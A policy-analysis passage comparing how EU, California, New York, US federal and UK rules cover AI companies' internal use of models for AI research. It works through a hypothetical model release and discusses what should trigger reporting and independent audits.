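Chan, Winter and colleagues go further and propose that governments consider requiring independent tests before a company uses a model internally, or placing auditors inside the company. They compare this to the supervision of nuclear plants and banks in the United States. The group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so the idea has some support inside the companies it would affect. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators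 would verify safety practices, report incidents and follow the company's published metrics. This would improve on self-reporting, but the arrangement is voluntary and the company could end it.

An evaluator inside the company would need the company's checkpoint scores and training records to look for evidence of transfer. The evaluator could also ask the company to run a missing test, which someone reading a published report can't do.

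### What present rules cover

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act allowed the European Commission to enforce them from August 2026.

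A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that can create systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to update their reports to the Commission if a model's capabilities change materially, so a large jump in cyber skill could lead to a new assessment. But Toner and colleagues found that the Code does little to reveal how much research AI is doing inside companies. They also warn that the Act may not cover internal use outside the EU, where most of the leading developers do their research.

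California's SB 53 covers internal use more explicitly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its strictest duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risk from internal use, though the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that they may redact trade secrets and security details. They must also review the framework at least once a year and publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains.

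Between releases, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The public doesn't see them, because *SB 53* exempts them from the state's public records law. Because they concern catastrophic risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, they would include a large improvement in a model's research ability only if the developer thought it added to such a risk.

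New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Chan, Winter and colleagues find that the New York, California and EU rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

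The US federal review of advanced AI models concentrates on hacking. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, made the review voluntary. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies compare a model's cyber abilities with a classified standard. If the model meets that standard, the government asks a participating developer for up to 30 days' access before the developer first releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch.

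In Britain, AISI tests leading models before and after deployment. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes this work as a collaboration with developers. AISI therefore depends on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models.

| Rules | AI research ability | Use inside the company | New assessment after a jump in one skill |
|---|---|---|---|
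| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Named in the Code | Partly, and perhaps not outside the EU | Yes for companies that signed the Code, if the change is material |
| California's SB 53 | Only as part of a catastrophic risk | Yes, in periodic summaries | No specific trigger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only as part of a severe risk | No set indicators of research use | No specific trigger |
| US executive order | No | No | A high cyber score leads to a request for access, but not to research tests |

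### One model under each set of rules

A hypothetical example shows how these rules work together. A large Californian developer has signed the EU Code and takes part in the federal review. On 1 February 2027, its newest checkpoint gets a cyber score far higher than expected from its general capability. Staff start using the model for research a week later. In March, tests show that it fixes almost twice as many research bugs as its predecessor. The company releases it to trusted partners and the public on 1 May.

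None of the US rules requires a report on 1 February, because a test score is not an incident. In Europe the company would have to notify the Commission if the model's training passed the computing threshold, regardless of its cyber score.

The federal government might get access to the model on 1 April, 30 days before the release. By then the company's researchers would have been using it for more than seven weeks. The government's experts would examine the model's hacking ability. AISI could test both its hacking and its research ability, if the company chose to share the model.

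The federal government might get access on 1 April, 30 days before the release and more than seven weeks after the company's researchers started using the model. Its experts would examine how well the model can hack. AISI could test both hacking and research if the company chose to share the model.

On release, the company would have to publish a report under California law and send a fuller, confidential one to the European Commission. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes this difference between public disclosure and disclosure to a regulator. The European report is more likely to mention the gain in research ability, since the Code names it. These rules would not require the company to say whether the security gain had caused the research gain.

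The company would have to report sooner if the model caused a serious incident. New York allows 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. An improvement in research ability that causes no incident would not trigger either deadline.

If the research score had jumped and the cyber score had stayed normal, the federal government would have no reason to ask for special access, and the other deadlines would stay the same. The US rules work best if dangerous research ability always comes with unusual hacking skill, and judging by Kimi K3, it might not.

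### What should trigger a report

A trigger tied to one domain lets officials name the harm they are worried about, and a successful attack on a test network is hard to dispute. The main weakness is that a developer can lower a model's cyber score by filtering the training data, as Moonshot AI did, without necessarily lowering its research ability. A cyber trigger can therefore give useful warning of cyberattacks and still be a poor substitute for a research test.

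A general trigger, such as a level on a capability index or an amount of training compute, would detect broad improvements that no single test reveals. But a fixed level soon stops distinguishing between leading models. If the best scores rise by 14 points a year, a trigger set 10 points above today's best score will apply to its first model in under nine months, and to nearly every leading model soon after. A specialised security model might still stay below it.

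Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest placing the strongest duties on companies whose models lead in AI research ability or exceed some meaningful level of it. Basing duties on the ability itself is the most direct approach, but it relies on slow and expensive tests, and companies could dispute the results for months.

Regulators could reasonably use general capability to decide which companies must report regularly. If a narrow skill jumps suddenly, they could then require the next research test sooner and use the results to decide what the company has to do.

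Any such rule costs money, and the cheapest metrics tend to be the least informative about judgement. Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider the capital share and staff surveys highly feasible. They rate the survey on high-stakes decisions only low to moderate, because companies would first have to define which decisions count. That survey and the distribution of computing power are also among the most commercially sensitive metrics. They therefore suggest that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. But with so few leading companies, a total could hide one company's acceleration, so the regulator would still need to see each company's figures.

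Government secrecy also causes problems. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants it published, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Smaller companies have to guess at the rules, which puts them at a disadvantage to large companies that know them and can prepare. The government has good reason to hide the test questions, since developers could train on them, but that doesn't justify hiding the procedure or a company's obligations.

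The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards, since these centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. This would take extra time but would give someone outside the agency a chance to catch a mistake.

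Other critics think detailed rules would come too early. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too soon to talk about auditing because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can't verify a safety claim that the company hasn't stated precisely. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop worried that strict duties might lead companies, which already share information informally with governments, to let their lawyers decide what to disclose. A law could also fix a list of indicators that soon became outdated.

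Chan, Winter and colleagues reply that governments can't wait for certainty, because a rapid acceleration would outpace normal policymaking. They also accept that powers to slow research could be abused, for example by a government that held back every company except a favourite. That risk is a strong reason to be careful with powers to stop work, but a much weaker reason not to collect information.

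The timing objection also applies more to some rules than to others. Companies can report how much computing power agents used, or how one checkpoint scored on two tests, without a settled science of AI risk. A law could require them to keep such records and show them to a regulator on request, and leave the exact list of indicators to guidance that officials can revise. If a cyber score jumped, the regulator could ask for the same checkpoint's research results within days, instead of waiting for the next summary or the public release.
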